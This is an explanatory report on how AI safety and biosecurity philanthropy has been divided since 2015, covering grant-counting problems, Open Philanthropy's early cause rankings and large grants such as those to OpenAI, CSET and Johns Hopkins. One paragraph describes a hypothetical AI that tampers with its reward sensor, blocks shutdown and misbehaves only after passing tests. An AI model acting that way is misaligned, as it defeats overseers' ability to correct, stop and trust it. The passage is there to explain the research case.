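# How philanthropists have divided money between AI safety and biosecurity since 2015

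## The funders, the two causes and how the split is counted

Since 2015 a small group of wealthy donors has paid for much of the world's work on AI safety and for most philanthropic work on catastrophic biological risk. AI safety grants aim to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Biosecurity grants aim to prevent pandemics, whether natural or from a laboratory, or to limit their damage. In biosecurity, these donors are most concerned with global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation, rather than the ordinary outbreaks that health ministries and larger foundations deal with. Many of them are longtermist funders, who give great weight to effects on future generations and therefore to preventing extinction or permanent collapse.

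The same few donors finance both AI safety and biosecurity. Even so, two careful people can add up the same grants for a given year and get quite different splits between the causes, mostly because they date or label the grants differently.

### What the grants buy

AI safety money pays for technical research, policy work and training. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave $4.1 million in 2025 to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI and builds tests of what AI models can do. In February 2025 it gave about $3 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage the technology, and a further $441,613 for GovAI's work bringing new people into the field. Smaller sums go to university laboratories and short courses, such as $140,382 for bootcamps at the non-profit ML4Good. The term "AI safety funding" excludes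 what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models.

Biosecurity money also pays for policy work and training, but more of it goes towards physical things. SecureBio, an American non-profit and regular recipient on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity list, received $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sources such as sewage. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington policy institute, received $6.53 million for fellowships, policy work and running costs. Open Philanthropy also gave $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of occupied rooms, and $1 million to the company Eradivir to develop an influenza drug.

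### The funders

Most of the money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Forbes India reported that by late 2025 they had given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025, and that the largest share had gone to global health rather than to AI or pandemics. Open Philanthropy, which Tuna chairs, recommends almost all of their grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work for other donors.

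The Future Fund was the grantmaking fund of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It lasted from February to November 2022.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. It gathers and assesses applications so that donors can decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's staff expect to distribute $20 million to $40 million in the 2026 round.

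The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller and specialised in funding individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. The average grant was therefore less than $43,000. The fund's managers decided in 2026 to close it.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises major donors. From August 2022 it also ran a public fund for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million when Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page announced the fund's closure in 2026. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which it says covers AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and coordination between great powers.

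Sentinel Bio is the specialist among these funders. The European Leadership Network's staff biography *Janika Schmitt* describes it as a non-profit fund for pandemic preparedness and biosecurity. Outside donors fund some of the grants associated with it. For example, one paid $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Sentinel Bio's advice, according to *Sentinel Bio Grant*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a website that keeps records of funders in this field.

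### Why published totals disagree

Much of the difficulty in counting the split comes from how multi-year grants are dated. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio $4 million for general support over three years (*SecureBio — General Support*). Counting by award date puts the whole $4 million in 2024, while estimating annual spending puts about $1.3 million in each of three years. Biosecurity totals are especially sensitive to this choice because the programme makes few grants and they are large. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page gives lifetime figures of more than 140 grants and more than $260 million, or about $1.9 million a grant. If three or four multi-year awards happen to fall in the same December, they can look like a change of strategy.

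Award totals can also include money that recipients have not received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a headline total of $34.33 million. At the time of the announcement, recipients had already received $6.15 million of this through fast advance grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Most of the rest had not yet been paid.

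*Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that Coefficient Giving lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It sometimes waits for the recipient to make an announcement, combines some similar grants into a single entry, and in rare cases leaves a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine the work. Any total for the most recent year is therefore provisional, and probably low. Independent trackers add further delay. When the developer of one tracker introduced it in *EA Grants Database*, a reader pointed out that it had no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although one of the funder's own pages had newer ones. EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, used to publish written reports on its grants, but *EA Funds has a public grants database* says they came out more slowly than its author would have liked.

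Some support does not appear as a grant. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing a test for any human virus, a five-year grant and also invested in it, according to Coefficient Giving. A list of grants captures only part of that support. The money came from the scientific research programme, which funds work on pathogen detection and countermeasures under its own heading, so a total based only on the biosecurity label misses some pandemic money. On the AI side, the largest item of this kind is Moskovitz's personal investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India put its value at an estimated $500 million in November 2025, by which time the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. It could one day pay for many grants. Contracts are a smaller gap because Coefficient Giving publishes some of those that resemble grants.

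Money spent on building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks is harder to divide between the two causes. Coefficient Giving keeps a separate fund for this, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page reports more than 250 grants and more than $400 million, much more than the biosecurity fund's lifetime total. The Opportunities fund pays for fellowships, career changes, academic research and groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. Coefficient Giving names AI and biotechnology as the fund's main concerns but does not divide the $400 million between them.

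Most of the $400 million that Open Philanthropy labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks" probably serves AI. For example, the label covers a grant of $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research". The Long-Term Future Fund had an equally general remit, yet in its last few years it had become mostly an AI fund, as its outgoing manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF*. Still, the labels alone don't give a reliable percentage, and assigning all $400 million to AI would be a guess about a sum larger than everything in the biosecurity fund.

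Finally, the same dollar can pass through several funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, has a Risks and Resilience Fund. From 2023 the fund passed its donations to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund, according to the charity's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, and those two made the grants. Open Philanthropy supported EA Funds, according to a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Longview Philanthropy's clients often use their own foundations to pay for projects it recommends, so both Longview and the foundation can reasonably count the grant as their own. Adding up every funder's published total would count some of this money two or three times.

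### One grant on two lists

Two grants to Global Shield show how much a label can affect the count. Global Shield is an advocacy organisation that presses governments to adopt policies against global catastrophic risks, starting with the United States and Australia. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield — Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, the funder recommended the grants, worth $2.32 million over two years, within both its AI and its biosecurity focus areas. Its database combined them into one entry with a single focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but that entry appeared on both the AI and the biosecurity lists.

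Adding up the biosecurity list counts Global Shield's $2.32 million grant as biosecurity money, while filtering by focus area first counts it as AI money. Joining the two lists without removing duplicates counts the grant twice, as $4.64 million, and an even split gives each cause $1.16 million. The 25 biosecurity entries that include the grant add up to $34.4 million, so leaving it out lowers their total by nearly 7 per cent.

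Errors of this sort can also overstate biosecurity's share. The same biosecurity list counts the full $5.1 million in general support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute that works on both AI and biological risk.

AI-biology work, which deals with biological risks that AI creates or worsens, raises the same difficulty, on a scale that could grow. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well AI models handle problems in laboratory virology. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to find out how a group of human experts working together would perform, as a baseline for the models' scores. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as AI, although the recipient is a biosecurity organisation and the risk is biological. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists the same grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so it could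 plausibly be counted in any of three categories. Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $18,548 for a dashboard of AI models' biological capabilities, and classed that grant as AI too.

These sums are too small to matter, but larger ones would change the ratio by more than one might expect. If a funder gives A dollars to AI and B dollars to biosecurity, relabelling x dollars of AI-biology work as biosecurity changes the ratio from A/B to (A − x)/(B + x), which lowers the numerator and raises the denominator. Suppose the funder gives $120 million to AI and $40 million to biosecurity in one year, a ratio of 3 to 1. Relabelling $10 million lowers the ratio to 2.2 to 1, although no recipient has gained or lost money. AI's total falls by 8 per cent, while biosecurity's rises by 25 per cent because it was smaller to begin with.

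### The counting rule

From here on, this report counts each award once, in full, in the year the funder made it and under the funder's own label. Grants to Global Shield and for SecureBio's work on AI models therefore count as AI grants. The report counts money with a general label, such as "Global Catastrophic Risks", separately from both causes. It excludes investments, and its figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are recommendations rather than payments. Where a published total follows a different rule, the report notes the difference beside the figure.

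Cumulative totals are dated because funders replace old figures when they update their web pages. The biosecurity fund's $260 million, for instance, was the total as of March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page.

Anyone can check a split made by this rule. A more accurate split would require someone to read every grant and judge its purpose, and two such readers would disagree about Global Shield. But the rule distorts the ratio by leaving out community-building money that mostly helps AI safety. It also excludes from biosecurity the AI-biology grants and the pandemic research that the science programme paid for. These omissions shift the ratio in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

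The record depends on the funders for more than labels, because several of the organisations that publish or host writing on this subject take their money. Open Philanthropy gave $816,000 in November 2024 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism — General Support* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the center in 2025. The same round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the online forum where much of the argument about these grants takes place, and $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs another such forum, LessWrong. The funders' staff have also overlapped. At one point the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and the two organisations then began separating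 from each other, according to the statement on Longterm Wiki.

The sums may still be right, since a funder knows better than anyone what it paid, and outsiders can often check an amount with the recipient. It is much harder to check a funder's account of why it preferred one cause or how well its grants turned out, and the people best placed to dispute that account may want a grant from the same funder.

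## Why Open Philanthropy chose both causes, 2014–2017

Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity before AI. In 2014 and again in early 2015, its staff ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks they had studied, then spent several months looking for someone to lead the work. AI initially ranked third, behind research on artificially cooling the climate. By May 2016, Open Philanthropy was committing more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause.

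Open Philanthropy's staff published much of their reasoning as they went along, so the change is fairly easy to follow, but nearly all the evidence comes from the people who made the decision.

### The three criteria

Open Philanthropy was then a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending health charities backed by strong evidence. It judged possible causes on three criteria. Importance is how much harm a problem could do. Neglectedness is how little money and attention it gets from others (the early documents use the opposite term, "crowdedness"). Tractability is how likely more work is to reduce the harm.

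Alexander Berger, then on GiveWell's staff, first applied the criteria to catastrophic risks as a group in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). He judged the risks important, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations. They also seemed neglected, because most of the people who would benefit from prevention are not yet born and cannot hold a government to account. They seemed less tractable, because humanity has little experience with such disasters and a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had made any difference. Berger tentatively concluded that importance and neglectedness outweighed the concerns about tractability.

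Berger then used a short calculation to set aside most natural hazards. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Humans have survived for roughly that long, so the natural risk is probably much lower. They have not lived with new technologies long enough to draw the same conclusion about them. Berger acknowledged that the argument is flawed because only a species that has survived can make it.

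Among human-made risks, nuclear weapons and climate change already had donors. Berger estimated that American philanthropists gave tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security and hundreds of millions to climate. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. That left three candidates, which he listed in order of preference: biosecurity, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI.

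### Biosecurity ranks first

Berger thought natural pandemics, above all influenza, were the greatest current danger in biosecurity and, more speculatively, that biotechnology could create worse ones later. The American government had spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012, but Berger could name only one American foundation then active in it, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. By influencing government spending, a donor could achieve far more than the size of its grants would suggest. Berger did not yet know what a donor should fund.

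Berger was much less sure about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. He thought a donor might usefully pay for a rigorous public assessment of the question, even if it confirmed the researchers' view. If GiveWell took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on the other two causes.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder and later Open Philanthropy's chief executive, added a note to Berger's post disagreeing with him. He considered AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", because the stakes could justify the work even if it had only a small chance of success.

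The update that Open Philanthropy published in early 2015 kept biosecurity first. AI shared the second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks. The staff also published informal ratings:

| | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 | 2 |
| Risk level, relative to other causes | High | High |
| Opportunities for a donor to reduce the risk | Relatively strong | Highly uncertain |
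| Need for a full-time specialist | Very high | Low |
| Worst scenario | Synthetic pandemic | Extremely powerful AI agent with misaligned values |
| Likelihood of that scenario within 100 years | Highly uncertain but quite plausible | Highly uncertain but plausible |
| Goal | Hire a specialist | Monitor the cause |

Biosecurity and AI were the only two causes on the list with a "High" risk rating. Their priority rankings differed because of what a donor could do next in each field. Biosecurity had many known gaps to fill, and the field was so complicated that the staff wanted a specialist to choose among them. In AI, the staff could not tell how much room there was for another donor. Geomagnetic storms had the same priority number as AI despite a risk rating of only "medium-low", which suggests that the ranking reflected readiness for grants at least as much as danger.

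The ratings were also rougher than they look in a table. Staff had marked some scenarios, including those for geoengineering, as "somewhat conjunctive". Karnofsky explained the term to a reader in a comment on GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, saying that such scenarios need several specific events to happen together, which makes them less likely. He added that for the most uncertain risks, this was "most of what we have to go on" in judging relative likelihood. Staff did not give this mark to the synthetic pandemic or the misaligned AI agent.

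### What moved AI up

Karnofsky had known the argument about AI since 2007, and in 2012 he rejected it in a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warned that a powerful AI system might pursue goals at odds with human values. His main reason was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to set them out.

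Karnofsky's longer personal account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes why he abandoned that assumption. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions but had no particular reasons for dismissing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then made a case much like MIRI's in his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. A conference in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, finally persuaded Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established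 field had the relevant expertise.

All this had happened by early 2015, when AI was still in the second tier. The remaining obstacle was doubt about whether AI risk was still neglected. Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on it, and Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced other donors too. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published in September, still started from the earlier goals, which put a biosecurity hire first and listed AI among several second priorities.

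The staff spent much of 2015 finding out how crowded the field was. They studied the grant competition FLI was running with Musk's money and decided to contribute to it. They then paid Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, to survey the field. By 2016 Musk had turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale. He thought crowding was largely no longer a concern.

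Karnofsky's forecasts changed during the same year. He forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the main statement of the case for AI as a cause, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He called that estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent.

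The forecast mainly affected how much priority AI received. Karnofsky wrote that he would still have wanted AI as a focus area if the chance of such systems within 20 years were negligible, but with lower priority. His biggest reservation was about tractability. He had long suspected that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that technical work done in advance would be useless, but this was less of a worry if the systems might arrive within two decades.

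Karnofsky had also come to think that researchers could already work on some of the problems. One example concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward. A program that plays a video game can do this by improving its score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then prevent anyone from switching the system off. Such a system might pass every test and misbehave only after release. He thought that researchers could start looking for designs that avoided the problem, and that even unsuccessful attempts would help build a field.

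He judged importance by expected value, in which a small chance of an enormous effect can outweigh a good chance of a modest one. He thought the stakes in AI were so much greater than those in Open Philanthropy's American policy causes, such as criminal justice reform, that they more than made up for a 10 per cent chance of relevance within 20 years. He did not make a similar comparison with pandemics, so his 2016 case explains why AI deserved a high priority but not how far, if at all, it should come ahead of biosecurity.

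### Personal views and ties

Karnofsky's change of mind about AI mattered because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given its leaders' judgement a large role in choosing causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in the organisation's decision to work on AI. The choice of biosecurity involved no similar change of mind, since Berger and Karnofsky had both accepted it as a priority by early 2015.

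The staff also had personal connections to the small group already working on AI risk, and disclosed many of these connections. Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy later hired, had worked at FLI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists conversations in 2011 with MIRI and with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI who later co-founded FLI and became the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of the organisations concerned with AI risk had links to the effective altruism movement, and Karnofsky considered himself a member.

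Karnofsky saw these connections mainly as an advantage. He thought a donor could easily do harm in this field, for instance by encouraging alarmist press coverage that led to bad regulation, and that a donor who knew the people involved was less likely to make such mistakes. But his reservations included the risk of an "echo chamber", since his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views.

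To get opinions from outside the circle, the staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. About three-quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. This was a reasonable but fairly weak check, because most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were also confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much support there was.

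### Staff time for AI, a spending target for biosecurity

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky wrote that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on the three criteria. Dewey would work on it full-time, while Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior staff member, would each spend significant time on it. Yet Karnofsky set no target for AI grants and warned that the total might be small that year, because few projects were ready for funding and the first task was to prepare for larger grants later.

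For biosecurity he planned at least $10 million in grants, the same minimum as for criminal justice reform and for farm animal welfare. After a long search, a biosecurity specialist had accepted the job of programme officer and was due to start soon. He planned to give biosecurity more money than AI but less senior staff time.

Karnofsky expected the attention to AI to leave him and Beckstead less time to choose new causes and to improve the way Open Philanthropy compared grants. The focus on AI was also one of his reasons for setting no target for scientific research. He did not list biosecurity among the areas that would get less attention.

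### Zabel's case for biosecurity in 2017

By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff had narrowed the range of biological risks they wanted to prevent. Claire Zabel, who worked there, said in a talk to an effective altruism audience that a global catastrophic biological risk would have to kill or severely harm a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza pandemic. That could mean hundreds of millions or even billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika did not qualify by that standard.

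Zabel ranked deliberate attacks as the greatest danger, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. She put natural outbreaks last because none had brought civilisation close to collapse in recent times, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a disease driving another mammal species extinct. Modern medicine also offers some protection, and very deadly infections may spread less because their victims are too ill to go out. But she also noted that travel now carries diseases around the world, and that countries depend on one another so heavily that a collapse in one place might spread.

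She conceded that deliberate attacks had little precedent either, but she feared them because of where the technology was heading. Gene editing was making it easier to create pathogens unlike any in nature. DNA synthesis was also getting cheaper, which made checking buyers a larger share of a supplier's costs and gave companies more reason to stop doing it. Viruses worried her most, because they can spread fast and few drugs work against a wide range of them.

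This emphasis differed from Berger's. In 2014 he had considered natural influenza the greatest current threat, and the early-2015 update had described it as an advantage that some projects would help against both ordinary and engineered pandemics. Zabel thought that pressing governments to take biosecurity seriously might still help against both, but that new drugs and vaccines for the most extreme threats would more often be useful only against those threats.

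The narrower aim also strengthened the case that biosecurity was neglected. Governments spent billions on biosecurity, but people in the field mostly discussed much smaller disasters. According to Zabel, talk of events that killed more than a million people had been "kind of taboo" until recently. Money was scarce, so researchers who needed grants had good reason to study small, more frequent outbreaks.

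Zabel then compared biosecurity with AI, which her audience knew better. She thought biological risk was the smaller threat to the far future. Biosecurity also had less upside, because safe AI could bring great benefits, while success in biosecurity would only prevent harm. More of the biological danger came from people who intended harm, and millions of people might one day be able to cause it, whereas only a few laboratories had advanced AI capabilities. But defenders could develop biological countermeasures without the cooperation of would-be attackers. A donor could, for example, pay for a new antiviral drug.

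Her ranking went a little further than the early-2015 update, which had called biosecurity the most threatening risk "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". The ranking was still a judgement without numbers, and Zabel described much of her thinking as preliminary. She also kept some of her reasoning private because she thought discussing particular biological risks in public could be unproductive. When someone asked how much it would cost to set up a laboratory capable of an attack, she declined to say. That caution was sensible, but it made the case for biosecurity harder for outsiders to test than the case for AI.

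### Worldview diversification

In December 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the name "worldview diversification" to its policy of supporting several very different kinds of cause. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven ways of helping the world's poorest people, another helping farm animals, and a third preventing global catastrophes. People who disagree about these may differ over facts, moral values, or how to act when both are uncertain. Open Philanthropy would put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

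Part of the argument for spreading the money was that returns diminish. Karnofsky's rough guess was that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause like AI or farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does five units of good under the best of them and one unit under each of the others. Spending ten such sums on the best worldview yields ten units, while spreading them evenly yields five plus nine, or fourteen. With returns diminishing at this rate, concentrating the money would be better only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument would fail if the difference were several orders of magnitude.

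He also argued from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that whoever got it should spend some on what the others cared about. With returns diminishing so steeply, the rich person would give up at most half the good they could have done by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal.

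The policy governed the split between catastrophic risks and other giving, but Karnofsky did not use worldviews to set a share for AI or biosecurity. He treated reducing global catastrophic risks as a single option to weigh against animal welfare or global health. The same concern for the long-term future supports both causes, which differ mainly on practical questions, such as how likely each disaster is and what a grant could do about it. Biosecurity can also appeal to people who care only about the present generation, because some of the work helps with ordinary pandemics.

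He also had not worked out a formula for dividing money between worldviews. In practice, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until the returns seemed to fall sharply, or until the money could clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff roughly compared possible grants with giving cash directly to poor people, or asked whether a grant would strengthen an important part of its field. In causes that looked especially promising or neglected, a grant only had to be a "reasonably strong" opportunity.

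Open Philanthropy could support both causes because it had enough money that grants to one did not have to reduce grants to the other. Karnofsky wrote in December 2016 that it could afford every grant that met its standards. At an event held by Open Philanthropy (2017) in San Francisco, he said that 2016 had been its first year of giving at a high level, with more than $100 million in grants besides those to GiveWell's top charities, and that it still wanted to give more.

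## Open Philanthropy's grants before and during COVID-19, 2016–2021

By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had awarded roughly $216 million for work on AI, very probably more than for biosecurity. About three-fifths of the AI money went to OpenAI and a new research centre at Georgetown University. Without grants that large, the two causes could receive similar amounts. In one series of awards from spring 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, their totals were almost identical.

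### The totals

The $216 million is calculated from a trend line. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, took the 107 AI grants listed on the funder's website in July 2022 and fitted a straight line to the annual totals for 2015 to 2021. He published the line rather than the sum of the grants, but the sum can be calculated from it because a line fitted this way always passes through the average of the data. The line rises by $9.34 million a year and, extended to 2025, reaches $105 million, or about $96 million in 2020 dollars. Its value seven years earlier, in 2018, is therefore about $31 million. Because 2018 is the middle year, that is also the annual average, which gives a total of about $216 million over the seven years. Only about $1 million of it dates from 2015.

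Hardly any year's total was close to the average. Grilo's figures imply that the annual totals had a standard deviation of about $31 million, as large as the average itself. If there had been no trend, chance would have produced a slope this far from zero about one time in nine. He found no useful trend in the size of individual grants either. Their sizes roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which a few enormous grants can make up most of the total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, whose data run to 2024, gives the funder's median AI safety grant as $257,000 and its average as $1.67 million.

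In 2022, Open Philanthropy's downloadable grants file gave each grant only one label, even where the website gave two, so a count based on the file could be badly wrong. Grilo found only three grants in it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and used the website's labels instead. A reader of *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of grants by funders associated with effective altruism, used the file and concluded that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI in the first part of 2022. The tally's compiler replied that one grant from that March was worth over $13 million and that the file listed it only under "Longtermism".

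The biosecurity fund's lifetime total was a little over $260 million in March 2026, which sets a rough ceiling on its grants through 2021. For biosecurity to have matched AI by the end of 2021, it would have had to receive only about $30 million between then and March 2026. That is hard to believe, given the size of its later grants. *Historical EA funding data* includes a reader's count of $14.4 million in biosecurity awards from the first part of 2022 alone. The programme also gave SecureBio $4 million in 2024 and, as Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals* mentions among related grants, $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2025. The ceiling is not exact because some pandemic research is listed under the science programme.

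### Five grants that move the ratio

Open Philanthropy made very large awards to both AI safety and biosecurity in 2017 and again in 2019. The table lists these five awards in millions of dollars and omits smaller ones. The biosecurity amounts are rounded.

| Award year | AI | Biosecurity | AI to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, 30 | Johns Hopkins, 16 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 2019 | Georgetown, 55 | Johns Hopkins, 20; Sherlock Biosciences, 18 | 1.4 to 1 |
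| Both years | 85 | 54 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Both years, without the largest award on each side | 30 | 34 | 0.9 to 1 |

Removing the largest grant on each side, Georgetown's for AI safety and the second Johns Hopkins grant for biosecurity, puts biosecurity slightly ahead. But that result depends on counting Sherlock as biosecurity, although its money came from the science programme. Without Sherlock, AI safety's lead grows from 1.6 to 1 across the five grants to 2.4 to 1, and it is still 1.9 to 1 with the two largest grants also removed.

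If each grant is spread evenly over its term, AI received more than twice as much as biosecurity in 2019. OpenAI's three-year grant and Georgetown's five-year grant together provided about $21 million that year, while the first Johns Hopkins grant, for three years, and Sherlock's, for five, provided about $9 million. Counting each grant in the year it was awarded suggests a much smaller gap.

Estimates of the whole field's spending differ for similar reasons. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, less than the $10 million yearly instalment to OpenAI alone. It also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that the effective altruism movement put about $40 million into AI safety in 2019. That is less than Georgetown's award that year, so 80,000 Hours cannot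 have counted the award in full. 80,000 Hours estimated biosecurity funding in 2019 at $41 million, which would make the two causes about equal.

### OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in general support. OpenAI was still a non-profit. Its founders had pledged up to $1 billion, and it could have continued without the grant. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership, under which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

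Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It hoped to influence how a leading laboratory approached the risks of its own technology. It also thought the connection would help its staff understand the field and give them more standing with other AI researchers. The case for the grant therefore depended little on how many researchers $30 million could employ, and comparing its cost-effectiveness with that of a biosecurity grant would have required estimating the value of a board seat.

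The personal ties described in the previous section were especially close for this grant. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Dario and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, gave Open Philanthropy technical advice and shared a house with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant.

In 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. It is very hard for an outsider to judge whether his presence made OpenAI safer. OpenAI could spend the money on any of its research, so the grant doesn't fit neatly in a total for AI safety. It counts here because Open Philanthropy labelled it as AI risk. Leaving it out would lower the total for 2015 to 2021 from about $216 million to $186 million.

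### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute in Washington. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. CSET planned to begin with AI and advanced computing, though its name was broad enough to cover other technologies, including biotechnology.

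Open Philanthropy wanted governments to have better advice before AI became much more powerful. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the organization's grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington institute, as examples of its support for training and advice on AI governance. It singles out competition between great powers over technology as a likely concern. Berger had made a similar case for biosecurity in 2014.

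A new institute also needs money before it has anything to show. Analysts will hesitate to leave secure jobs for a centre with a single year's budget, so the grant's five-year term made it easier to hire them. The long term also made the 2019 AI total a poor measure of how much other AI work Open Philanthropy supported that year.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $47 million more in two awards, bringing its total support for CSET to over $100 million. It also awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses this award to explain why the annual totals fluctuate. The two centres were awarded about $58 million in 2021, nearly twice the average annual total for all AI grants.

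### Johns Hopkins, 2017 and 2019

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was the main established institution on the biosecurity side. Its researchers had worked on epidemics and biological weapons for nearly two decades and had close contacts in the American government. Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million over three years in early 2017, then about $20 million in 2019. Both grants paid for the centre's general work and for a greater focus on global catastrophic biological risks, which few health institutes studied.

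Open Philanthropy had to create an AI policy institute, CSET, but in biosecurity it could expand one that already had experienced staff. It intended part of the money to shift the centre's work towards the extreme events that Zabel thought the field neglected. Open Philanthropy's influence over this small field also drew criticism in a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

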